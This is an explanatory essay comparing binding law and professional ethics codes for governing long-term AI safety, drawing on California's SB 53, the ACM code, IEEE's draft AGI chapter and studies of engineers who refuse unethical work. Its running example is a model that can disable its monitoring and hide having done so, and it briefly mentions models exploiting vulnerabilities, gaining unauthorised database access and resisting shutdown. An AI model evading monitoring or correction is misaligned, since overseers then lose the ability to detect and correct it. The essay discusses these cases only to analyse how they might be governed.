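# Law or professional ethics for long-term AI safety, and when to regulate

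## What is the choice between binding law and professional ethics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems far more capable than the ones they sell now, and some people who study this work expect those systems to be dangerous. Societies have long restrained people who do dangerous work through laws, which courts and officials enforce, and through professional ethics, such as the codes that medical associations began drafting in the nineteenth century. Some writers on AI want law to address the harm that AI does today and professional ethics to address the harm it might do later. Others think this would leave the worst dangers to the weaker of the two restraints. The two sides disagree partly about values, but also a good deal about facts, such as whether codes change what engineers do and how long a legislature needs to make a law.

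### The instruments

Binding law means rules that a court or public authority can enforce: statutes, regulations, liability rules (which make people pay for damage they cause) and ratified treaties. The European Union's AI Act is an example. Soft law means published norms that no court enforces directly. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gary Marchant (2019) counts private standards, codes of conduct, best practices and certification programmes among its forms. A professional ethics code is soft law that a professional body sets for its individual members. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, as in the White House Accord of September 2026.

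Four questions separate these instruments better than their names do.

| | Who writes the rule? | Whom does it bind? | Who detects a breach? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Legislatures, regulators, courts, states by treaty | Everyone the text covers, willing or not | Regulators, prosecutors, injured people, whistleblowers | Fines, damages, court orders, sometimes prison |
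| Professional code | A professional body | Its individual members | Mostly people who complain to the body | A reprimand, suspension or expulsion |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with a government | The company that made it | The company itself, journalists, outside researchers | Bad publicity, and now and then a claim of deceptive practice |
| Guidelines and technical standards | Standards bodies, governments, industry groups | Nobody, unless a contract, insurer or funder insists | Certifiers and business partners | Loss of a certificate, a contract or insurance cover |

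The names "law" and "professional ethics" don't always show how binding a rule is. Japan enacted an AI statute in June 2025, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that it encourages businesses to cooperate and imposes no penalty on those that do not. By the last column of the table, it is closer to soft law. Medicine, by contrast, is a statutory profession, meaning that law backs its entry requirements, code and discipline, so a doctor who breaks the code can lose the right to practise. AI development has no equivalent, as *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) pointed out, and an engineer can work on the most advanced models without belonging to any professional body.

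### A fault found a week before release

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California is testing a model that the company plans to release in a week. She finds that the model can turn off its monitoring software and hide that it did. Her manager wants to keep the release date.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe the conflict an engineer faces. Society wants a safe product, the company wants to profit and survive in its market, and the engineer wants to keep her job first and do right by society second. Their example is a hiring tool that discriminates against minorities. They say developers regularly approach them at conferences about such cases and ask whether to risk their jobs.

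The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society of computing professionals, gives members fairly clear instructions. They must report any signs of risk that might result in harm, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". Members should also take extraordinary care over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it needs frequent reassessment or "should not be deployed". Members need not keep information confidential if it is evidence of a breach of the code.

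The code is hard to enforce in this case. It does not bind the company, which is not a member of ACM, and she could complain about her manager only if the manager is a member. Under ACM's 2022 procedures, the society aims to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months of deciding to proceed. A contested case can then go to a closed hearing before ACM's Council, where a sanction needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. By then the model has been on sale for months. The heaviest penalty is expulsion. Retaliating against someone who reports in good faith also breaches the code, but ACM can punish only members for it and has no power to give her job back.

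A voluntary commitment might help sooner. Many large developers have published safety frameworks describing which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. If her company has promised not to release a model that can evade its monitoring, she can cite that promise to her manager. But the company wrote the promise and decides whether her finding is covered by it. Outsiders will hear of the fault only if the company publishes it or she leaks it.

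California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), is a binding law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model evading its developer's control.

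So the act lets the state enforce the company's own promise. If the framework rules out releasing this model, releasing it is a violation. Publishing a summary that misleads readers about the danger may also be a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which a company faces the heavier duties. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

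The duty to report incidents would probably not help her. It applies to "critical safety incidents", and a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to draw out that behaviour does not count as one. Had the same thing happened in ordinary use inside the company, and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have had 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The release is in seven. (Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.)

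The act does protect her if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. She is then a "covered employee" and may take her concern to the Attorney General, provided she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the company dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A colleague who works on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The same late amendments removed contractors from the new protection.

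The code requires her to speak but gives her almost no protection if she does, while SB 53 protects her but does not require her to say anything. SB 53 also does not set a safety test that the model has to pass. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no substantive standard in California law that an advanced model must meet before release. The binding law in this example therefore does less to keep a faulty model off the market than the word "binding" suggests.

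### Present harm and long-term danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ, which is one reason forecasts of its arrival differ. Long-term AI safety means preventing severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including loss of human control over them. Present harm is harm that AI systems already in use do to identifiable people, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool scores lower because of race.

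These terms separate harms by how well they are understood as well as by date, since a future harm can still be well understood. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, illustrates this with self-driving cars. Their exact failure rate may be unknown, but crashes are a familiar harm, and a regulator can compare those caused by machines with those caused by human drivers. With general AI turning on its makers, both the probability and the nature of the harm are uncertain. This difference in evidence would remain even if the date were known. The Foresight Institute (2022), reporting on a meeting about AGI forecasts, likewise thought it more instructive to compare high-risk scenarios than to refine timelines.

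There is also a difference in mechanism. When a hiring tool discriminates, some employer chose to use it, and a court can hold that employer responsible. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that as companies approach AGI their systems will become more able to cause catastrophic harm with no human intermediary, and that governing them will take new legal foundations. (Its proposal is an unusual one: to give such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain claims in court.)

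Evidence of AI dangers can change quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that dangers which were hypothetical when the act passed are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These dangers could be documented without agreement that AGI had arrived. Anyone who assigns dangers to law or to professional ethics according to how clear they are should therefore expect to reassign some of them, perhaps within a year.

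### The two-track position and its rivals

The case for regulating present harms by law, and leaving AGI to professional ethics for now, rests on what a statute needs. It has to specify who must do what, clearly enough for a court to tell whether they did it. Legislators can do this for present harms, since there are victims, defendants and rights that most legal systems already recognise. With AGI, nobody knows how the systems will work, who will build them or what failure will look like, so legislators would have to guess. Rules based on a bad guess can burden useful work, fix the wrong precautions in place and persuade the public that somebody has dealt with the problem. The people closest to the technology are likely to see the real danger first, and they can revise a professional code across borders and faster than a parliament can amend an act. Legislators' time is also short, and people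 whom AI is already wronging have a strong claim on it. On this view, engineers have a serious duty towards the future, but a court could not yet sensibly enforce it.

Marchant comes close to this position, with some reluctance. Marchant argues that governments should certainly regulate the "slivers" of AI that suit traditional regulation, but that the field moves too fast for regulators to keep up, and that no existing agency covers many of its risks, including existential risks from future superintelligence. Marchant therefore accepts soft law as a "second best" way to fill the gap, but worries about enforcement because only the good companies comply.

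One rival position is to use law for both current and long-term risks. An essay in Lawfare criticises technology executives who talk only about long-term risks while fighting regulation today, but it also insists that those risks are real and possibly existential. California's SB 53 suggests what the long-term half of this approach might look like. The legislature's findings list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, and say voluntary frameworks were not enough because not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. All three states mainly use process regulation, meaning duties to test, document, report or disclose,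 rather than substantive limits on what a company may build or sell.

Another rival position is to pass no new AI statute yet and rely on soft law and existing courts. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, pairs ethical codes and audits with "ex-post" hard law, which applies after harm has happened. This is a reasonable way to handle a faulty product, but it looks much weaker against a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

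The remaining option is to start with codes and add law later. Marchant reports that in 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords proposed a code of conduct for AI across all sectors, which could later become the basis for statute "if and when this is determined to be necessary". Chesterman similarly argues that measures such as a kill switch should become mandatory if the path to general AI becomes clearer. But unless someone settles in advance what would count as clear, and who decides, law may never follow, even though nobody chose that outcome. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns of this result, a decade of voluntary commitments that ends with no enforceable accountability. Its example is the executive order of June 2026, which lets companies submit unreleased models for federal review but rules out mandatory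 licensing.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the choice between these four positions depends on whether codes restrain anyone. The two-track position depends entirely on codes for long-term safety. The codes-first position depends on them at least until the law is in place. Supporters of law for both don't rely on codes, and would lose little if codes worked well.

The choice also depends on whether legislative lead time, the period from a law's proposal to the day its duties can be enforced, is shorter than the time left before the danger. If AGI is decades away, a legislature can watch how professional codes work and step in later, but if it is two or three years away, waiting for clear evidence may amount to deciding against law.

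The hardest factual question is whether legislators can write a useful law about a danger they do not yet understand. California tried in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", in the words of a California State Assembly analysis. Chesterman describes the problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control before its effects are known and hard to control afterwards. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a partial way out, because a duty to assess and disclose produces the evidence that later rules will need. If they are right, the main objection to early law is much weaker, at least for process regulation, though it remains as strong against substantive limits, which require legislators to know what they are forbidding.

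Both approaches could also fail. Professional codes might restrain nobody, and early statutes might miss their target. Lawmakers would then have to choose between a law that imposes burdens but protects little and a delay that nobody can undo.

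## Why leave long-term AI safety to the profession?

Writers who would keep law for present harms and leave AGI to professional ethics seldom set out their whole argument. Most give one or two reasons and take the others for granted. The full argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, or whether it will.
2. Nobody knows what form it will take, so a statute cannot define the thing it is meant to regulate.
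3. Law changes slowly, so a mistake in an early statute will last for years.
4. The people who build AI have the knowledge that good rules would need.
5. Legislators and the public can attend to only so much, and attention to remote dangers comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now.

Most of these premises don't favor the profession over government. Not knowing when AGI will arrive or what form it will take is a reason to wait, or to write rules that an agency can easily revise, and a government can do either without a professional body. The slowness of law is a reason to give statutes an expiry date or to prefer guidelines, which a ministry can issue just as an engineering society can. Scarce attention is a reason to work on something else, and it applies to an ethics committee as much as to a parliament. Only the claim about knowledge favors practitioners, and it isn't enough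 on its own, because governments that need expert knowledge usually hire or consult experts. Aviation regulators employ engineers and pilots, but airlines don't certify their own aircraft. To justify self-government, one must also assume that practitioners will act on what they know even when their employers don't want them to.

### An unknown date

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), describes overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion" in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Some members wanted more research to define such an explosion better. But the subgroup on these questions mainly suggested telling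 the public how unlikely radical outcomes were, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs thought the two meetings shared the goal of social responsibility for scientists, and they hoped to write an equally crisp report. But they thought the need for the meetings was very different, because the biologists had faced a sudden advance, while AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

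The White House reached a similar view seven years later. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and it pointed to a long history of excessive optimism about AI. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

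The Council's own evidence was weaker than that. A footnote gave expert estimates of AGI's arrival ranging from 2030, then only fourteen years off, to centuries away. Someone who does not know the date has to plan for the early part of the range as well as the middle. Past failed predictions show that forecasters make mistakes, but AGI could arrive earlier than they predict as well as later.

Barack Obama, then president, gave a better version of the argument in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI. Obama suggested watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If they appeared over three or five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". In this version, waiting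 is reasonable as long as there will be a warning and people will act on it.

Researchers at the White House workshops named some warning signs. One was a system that could handle a much wider range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that did all routine housework as well as a person. Another was a single method that replaced the separate methods then used for separate problems. They also mentioned particular technical advances, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one domain to another. Robots still cannot do all the housework, but large neural networks now handle language, images and computer code by broadly the same method, and transfer learning is ordinary practice. Much of what the researchers listed has therefore already happened, but the list did not cover what a government should do in response.

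### An unknown form and a slow legislature

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) asked whether the European Union's plans for AI law were relevant to AGI. The draft AI Act of 2021 directly regulated only some types of narrow AI, meaning systems that excel in one given context. Mahler judged the darker scenarios of superintelligence "highly controversial and uncertain" and therefore thought that regulating existing narrow AI should be a priority. This ranks the tasks by urgency but does not assign AGI to the profession. According to Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Mahler also warned that once somebody deploys AGI without specific regulation, it will be too late to shape its introduction, and there may not be enough time or expertise to regulate it.

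Doker takes the premise about form further than Mahler does. Nobody knows how AGI will emerge, or whether a state, a company or a research centre will build it. Law needs firm definitions to set out rights, duties and means of enforcement, yet psychologists do not agree on what general intelligence is, even in humans. Doker concludes from this that the period before AGI is the best time to work out how to regulate it, with rules that lawmakers keep revising. Advocates of professional ethics start from the same uncertainty but recommend leaving long-term AI safety to the profession instead.

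They can both do so because they have different kinds of law in mind. A ban on AGI or a design standard for it would have to define AGI, which is hard to do in a bill, but a duty on developers can be written without a definition. In a passage Mahler quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in 2008 that legislation could require researchers to report publicly on how they meant to keep AI friendly, or penalise researchers whose systems caused damage. Neither duty depends on the form AGI takes. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are fairly close to the first, and the law uses thresholds of computing power and revenue, rather than a definition of AGI, to determine which developers it covers. The premise about form therefore counts mainly against substantive limits.

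The complaint that law is slow combines two worries, that legislators will act too late and that they will be unable to correct what they enact. The AI Act gives some evidence on both. The final text of 2024 covered general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance that may ease the fear that regulators are always behind, but it leaves open whether the rules are enforceable or will age well. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about a year and a half after the Commission proposed the Act, while legislators were still considering the bill, and they changed what it covered. Had they worked faster, they might have passed a statute that missed the most important systems of the next few years, and then had to amend it.

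Drafters sometimes try to avoid this by writing technology-neutral laws, so that existing wording covers new inventions. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* (2025) cautions against equating neutral wording with durable law, and argues that strict neutrality can obscure political choices that are essential to AI regulation. Because the form of AGI is unknown, lawmakers cannot avoid those choices by using vaguer words.

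Professional codes of ethics can change faster than statutes, but the ACM kept its previous code for 26 years, from 1992 to 2018.

### Scarce attention

The White House report argues for dealing with present risks first. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the right policies in the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to attack the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding research on longer-term ones. If that is right, nobody has to settle whether AGI is coming, and putting present harms first leaves us almost as well prepared for future ones.

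This argument holds for many measures. A government that tests medical AI, for example, employs people who could learn to test more general systems. The argument fails for measures that take years to set up and are worth having mainly if the fears about long-term safety are justified. A treaty on the most dangerous kinds of AI development is one example, and legal power to inspect models before their release may be another. Regulating present problems by law and leaving future ones to professional ethics would postpone these measures.

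Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put the attention premise more bluntly in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, they object that AGI and superintelligence get "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance. They add that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They want better governance of powerful models and do not propose leaving the larger risks to engineers.

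Whether attention to AGI takes attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer has probably changed over time. Haney (2018) made the opposite complaint in *The Perils & Promises of Artificial General Intelligence*, that legal scholars wrote about regulating current systems and generally ignored or dismissed AGI. Lawmakers can also address both at once. For example, an inspector who examines how a company tests its models for hacking ability is dealing with a present danger and practising for a later one.

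### What practitioners know

The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, came closest to making the whole argument. In its 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI reprinted in part, Ryan Hagemann wrote that AGI was unlikely in the near term, that the risk of a runaway system was speculative, and that officials should not discuss it in alarming terms. He added that private ventures were already thinking about the serious implications and were "ahead of the curve". His chief example was OpenAI, then a non-profit research company that said it had no need to generate a financial return. OpenAI now sells its models and has investors who expect a return, so the example now supports the other side. Companies also differ from a profession because they have no duty to put the public ahead of their owners.

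The professional societies did not claim authority over AGI. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. ACM's special interest group on AI wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Both societies thought there was little to govern. AAAI was willing to involve the state where it saw a real problem. It asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control of them, and gave high-speed trading as an example of an arms race already under way. The National Science and Technology Council supported ethical training for AI practitioners but wrote that "ethics alone is not sufficient", because practitioners also need technical methods to act on good intentions.

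The AAAI panel had one clear success in anticipating future dangers. Its subgroup on shorter-term problems warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learned about its victims. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". AI models have since found and exploited unknown flaws in software, so the warning was a good one. But it seems inconsistent with the panel's calm about loss of control. These researchers were ready to act without evidence when a danger resembled something they already understood.

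Andrew Critch of MIRI gave a reason for doubting that this foresight extends to AGI. Machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers built things and saw what happened, Critch wrote in a submission to the White House, and as a result they had less of the habit, common in computer security, of searching for ways in which their own system might fail. MIRI exists to study such failures and so has an interest in the point. But an engineering body conceded something similar in the same year. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) noted that researchers are always subject to biases that might make them too optimistic about the dangers of their work. (IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organisation.)

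Expert opinion has also changed since 2009. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) cites surveys of thousands of leading AI researchers that gave a 19% probability of losing control of future AI systems, resulting in human extinction or something similarly bad. The comparison with 2009 is rough, because the AAAI panel was a small invited group that assigned no probabilities. Still, a government that defers to experts would have been reassured in 2009 but has a reason to act now. Anyone who relies on practitioners' expertise also has to accept it when they are alarmed, so the premise about their knowledge no longer fits well with the advice to put AGI aside.

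### What the profession wrote

AAAI asked its 2008 panel to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The panel's interim report proposed more research and public outreach, but no guidelines or constraints. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that long-running study back to the panel, but a study, while useful, does not give engineers guidance on what to do.

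IEEE's volunteers went much further. Their draft of December 2016 had a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, from a committee led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The IEEE Global Initiative recommended that teams put significantly more effort into safety as their systems grew more capable. It said systems should be corrigible, meaning operators can shut them down or modify them without resistance. It also said they should be "safe by design". A system does not meet that standard if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and is merely prevented from doing so. Tripwires, monitors and sealed test environments should be a backup in case the design is wrong.

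The committee thought it might be very hard to add safety late, and gave an example from ordinary software. The designers of the C programming language chose a way of marking the end of a piece of text that saved memory. That choice left programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging software weaknesses decades later. The committee argued that waiting carries risks too, because early mistakes in engineering can be as hard to undo as the early mistakes in law that supporters of delay warn about.

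It also recommended review boards of impartial experts to follow a project from its start. The team should decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, and the draft suggested three: a system that dramatically outperforms expectations, one that rapidly improves itself, and one that fails to be corrigible. Researchers who thought their laboratory was falling behind the best safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. This detailed guidance, written nine years before SB 53, shows that specialists can say something useful about a technology that does not yet exist, which weakens the premise about form. But the committee left it to each organisation to set up a board, and did not say whether a board could stop a project.

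A second draft followed in December 2017. It kept the chapter, and the initiative invited comments on the draft (IEEE Global Initiative, *EADv2 Feedback*). The first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019 with eleven chapters, none about AGI. According to the acknowledgements, the organisers could not include the chapter "for timing reasons", along with two others on autonomous weapons and extended reality, but it might appear later, after IEEE had reviewed and accepted it. The recommendations seem to have missed a deadline, and there is no sign that anyone rejected them.

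The 2019 edition kept its advice to governments, which includes regulating "to ensure public safety and responsible system design". So a professional body asked the state to do its part of the two-track arrangement, but left the norms for AGI, which were the profession's part, out of the finished book.

The Asilomar AI Principles came from a January 2017 conference that the Future of Life Institute organised at the same site as the AAAI meeting. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under the last five, which deal with longer-term issues, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance. Efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Systems that improve or copy themselves need "strict safety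 and control measures", and any superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity. The principle on expected impact in effect rejects the 2009 panel's reasoning, because a small probability of an enormous loss can still justify a large effort. The five principles don't specify which measures would be strict enough or who would check.

ACM's 2018 code avoids the problem of defining AGI or superintelligence because it mentions neither. One clause requires computing professionals to reassess systems with unpredictable risks frequently or not deploy them. Read strictly, it might keep the first AGI off the market. But a developer can satisfy the clause by reassessing the system frequently, and the clause is about deployment, so it offers little guidance on a model that is dangerous during training or internal use. Another clause concerns systems that become part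 of society's infrastructure. If appropriate standards of care do not exist, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure ...". For AGI they mostly do not exist, and the code sets no deadline for writing them. The code's advantage over the IEEE chapter and the Asilomar Principles is that ACM can expel a member who breaks it.

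## Can a professional code bind the people who build AI?

A code of ethics can advise people who want to behave well but are unsure how, and it can change the consequences of refusing an order. The ACM code and IEEE's draft chapter on AGI mostly give advice. But an engineer who finds that a model can evade its monitoring already knows that something is wrong. She worries that if she refuses to release it, she could lose her job and see a colleague release it the next day.

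### Why refusal has to be general

Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each person who does so pays a price high enough to put them off. An engineer who refuses alone is easy to replace. If every engineer followed the same code, her employer would have nobody else to ask, and refusing would become fairly safe. Strümke and colleagues think this would help companies too. A company that behaves well may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, but the rival gains nothing if it can't find engineers willing to do the work. (Companies that made such an agreement among themselves would have to think about antitrust law.)

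A small example with invented numbers shows what the argument assumes. Suppose the engineer loses 10 points if she loses her job. She loses 2 points if anyone builds the dangerous system, partly because the harm affects her as a member of society and partly because it troubles her conscience. She loses 1 point if she quarrels with her manager but keeps her job.

| | Other engineers would do the work | Other engineers would refuse |
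|---|---|---|
| She does the work | −2 | −2 |
| She refuses | −12 | −1 |

If an engineer refuses to build a harmful system that others would build anyway, the harm still happens and she also loses her job. But if her colleagues would refuse too, the company can't replace her, so her refusal stops the project and she does slightly better by refusing. She doesn't have to become braver or more public-spirited to refuse, but she does have to believe that her colleagues would do the same.

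With these numbers, the engineer faces what game theorists call a coordination game, because her best choice depends on what she expects others to do. Strümke and colleagues say that the familiar metaphors for social dilemmas, such as the tragedy of the commons, do not fit this case. On an overgrazed common, each farmer gains by adding a cow whatever the neighbours do. Among engineers, general compliance and general refusal can both last once established, and a code could move a profession from one to the other by setting out what its members can expect of each other.

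The expectation has to be nearly universal, however, because a company doesn't need most engineers to agree. If each engineer would refuse with probability *q*, and the company can ask *n* of them, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − *q*^*n*. If the company can ask 20 engineers and each has a 90% chance of refusing, it finds a willing one 88% of the time. If the chance of refusing is 99%, it still finds one 18% of the time. This assumes that engineers decide independently and that one is enough; a project that needs many willing engineers is easier to stop.

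When most engineers refuse, the company also has reason to pay more to the few who are willing. If it offers a bonus worth 5 points, an engineer who does the work ends up with 3 points, compared with −1 if she refuses. The threat of expulsion from the profession deters her only if her expected loss is more than 4 points. If only one breach in ten leads to expulsion, being expelled must be a loss of more than 40 points, or four times the loss of one job. Losing the right to work in the field might be that bad, but losing ACM membership is not. If she expects her colleagues to give in, the loss from being expelled must be over 100 points even without a bonus, because refusing would lose her the job and the work would go ahead anyway.

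A code can therefore bind AI developers in this way only if it covers nearly everyone who could do the work, breaches are discovered reasonably often, and expulsion is a severe penalty.

### What happens when engineers object

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who had faced ethical concerns about software they worked on, and interviewed 21. Some of them had met the problem in the table. One turned down a contract and said "the company hired someone else", adding that it might have been better to take the contract and do the job badly. People who were hard to replace had more influence. An interviewee who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told a manager "you are going to have to write me up or fire me", and the company reconsidered the update. Another was the only competent developer on a project and thought it had probably ended when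 they left.

Savings, family support and having no dependants made it easier to refuse. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs had much less freedom to do so. One interviewee thought managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if it came from a large group. But only one of the 21 brought up forming a union, and that person had been trying to organise alone.

In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after employees acted together to oppose it. They managed this without a professional body or a licence, which suggests that widespread refusal inside one important company can sometimes be enough. But organisers of a later walkout at Google said the company had demoted and sidelined them.

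Many developers have been asked by an employer to contribute to software they considered unethical. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, and 68 of the 181 who answered the question said this had happened to them. Of those who had seen ethical problems at work, a quarter could rarely or never intervene. Many developers would probably go along with such a request. In a survey of 421 developers by scholars in Oslo, 74% said they would implement a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

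Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their search for work. Nearly all had some ethics teaching in their degrees. On average they ranked ethical concerns below every other factor listed, including pay and location, and many argued that if they didn't take a job somebody else would. Yet they thought their field cared less about ethics than they did. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought this was the field's view. For companies that damage people's mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%.

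If the students judged themselves accurately but misjudged each other, some engineers comply only because they underestimate their colleagues. A code that many people signed publicly could then do some good even without penalties. The students may instead have described themselves too kindly. Among those who had concerns and had applied to a company involved in the practice, only 55% said that learning about it made them less likely to apply. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to settle the matter, but a professional society could test this cheaply by asking its members what they would refuse to build and publishing the answers.

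### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code works as a source of advice. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems, seven of them taken from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum. For each problem, they chose between two actions or said that they were unsure.

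The researchers told about half of the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who seemed not to have looked at the full code did not change this result.

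One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected an emissions test and reduced the car's pollution only while the test lasted. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. In the real case, Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

The experiment has limits, most of which McNamara and colleagues point out. People may not do what they say they would do, and real problems rarely offer only two choices. With about fifty professionals in each group, the test would usually miss a code that changed one answer in ten. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the researchers measured what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. That effect may be smaller than the code's effect on people who had heard no reminder.

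The more important limit for judging whether a code can bind anyone is that participants decided alone and faced no consequences. They had no colleagues who might also refuse, no manager and no disciplinary committee. A vignette study can show whether reading a code changes people's minds, but not whether they would act differently if everyone around them had to follow it, which is the case Strümke and colleagues care about. Nobody seems to have run that experiment or repeated the original one.

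McNamara and colleagues found that only 39 of the 105 professionals in their study knew that ACM had a code. They also found that 19 students recognised the Volkswagen story, and that none of these would write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases could influence engineers more than a list of principles does, though those students may already have been more alert to ethics. Long-term safety has few such cases so far, and the worst ones would come too late for anyone to learn from them. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) also criticises codes of conduct for failing to guide engineers in uncertain situations. Most decisions about systems more capable than today's are made in such situations.

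Research on codes in other kinds of work is more favourable. A meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that codes improve ethical decisions and behaviour, and so do enforcement and support from senior managers. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) looked beyond whether a company had a code to what the code contained, how managers communicated it and whether they made it part of the organisation. Together these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour people had observed.

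These results mostly concern companies' own codes and may not carry over to AI safety. A company that forbids bribery or false expense claims usually wants its staff to obey, because a breach can cost it money or lead to legal action. In the cases that matter for AI safety, the employer wants the engineer to break the professional code. Enforcement and support from senior managers, which help a corporate code, would then work against the professional one. Even corporate codes may do little to make people speak up. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a study of 613 American management accountants, found less perceived wrongdoing in organisations that had codes, but no greater readiness to report it.

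### The comparison with medicine

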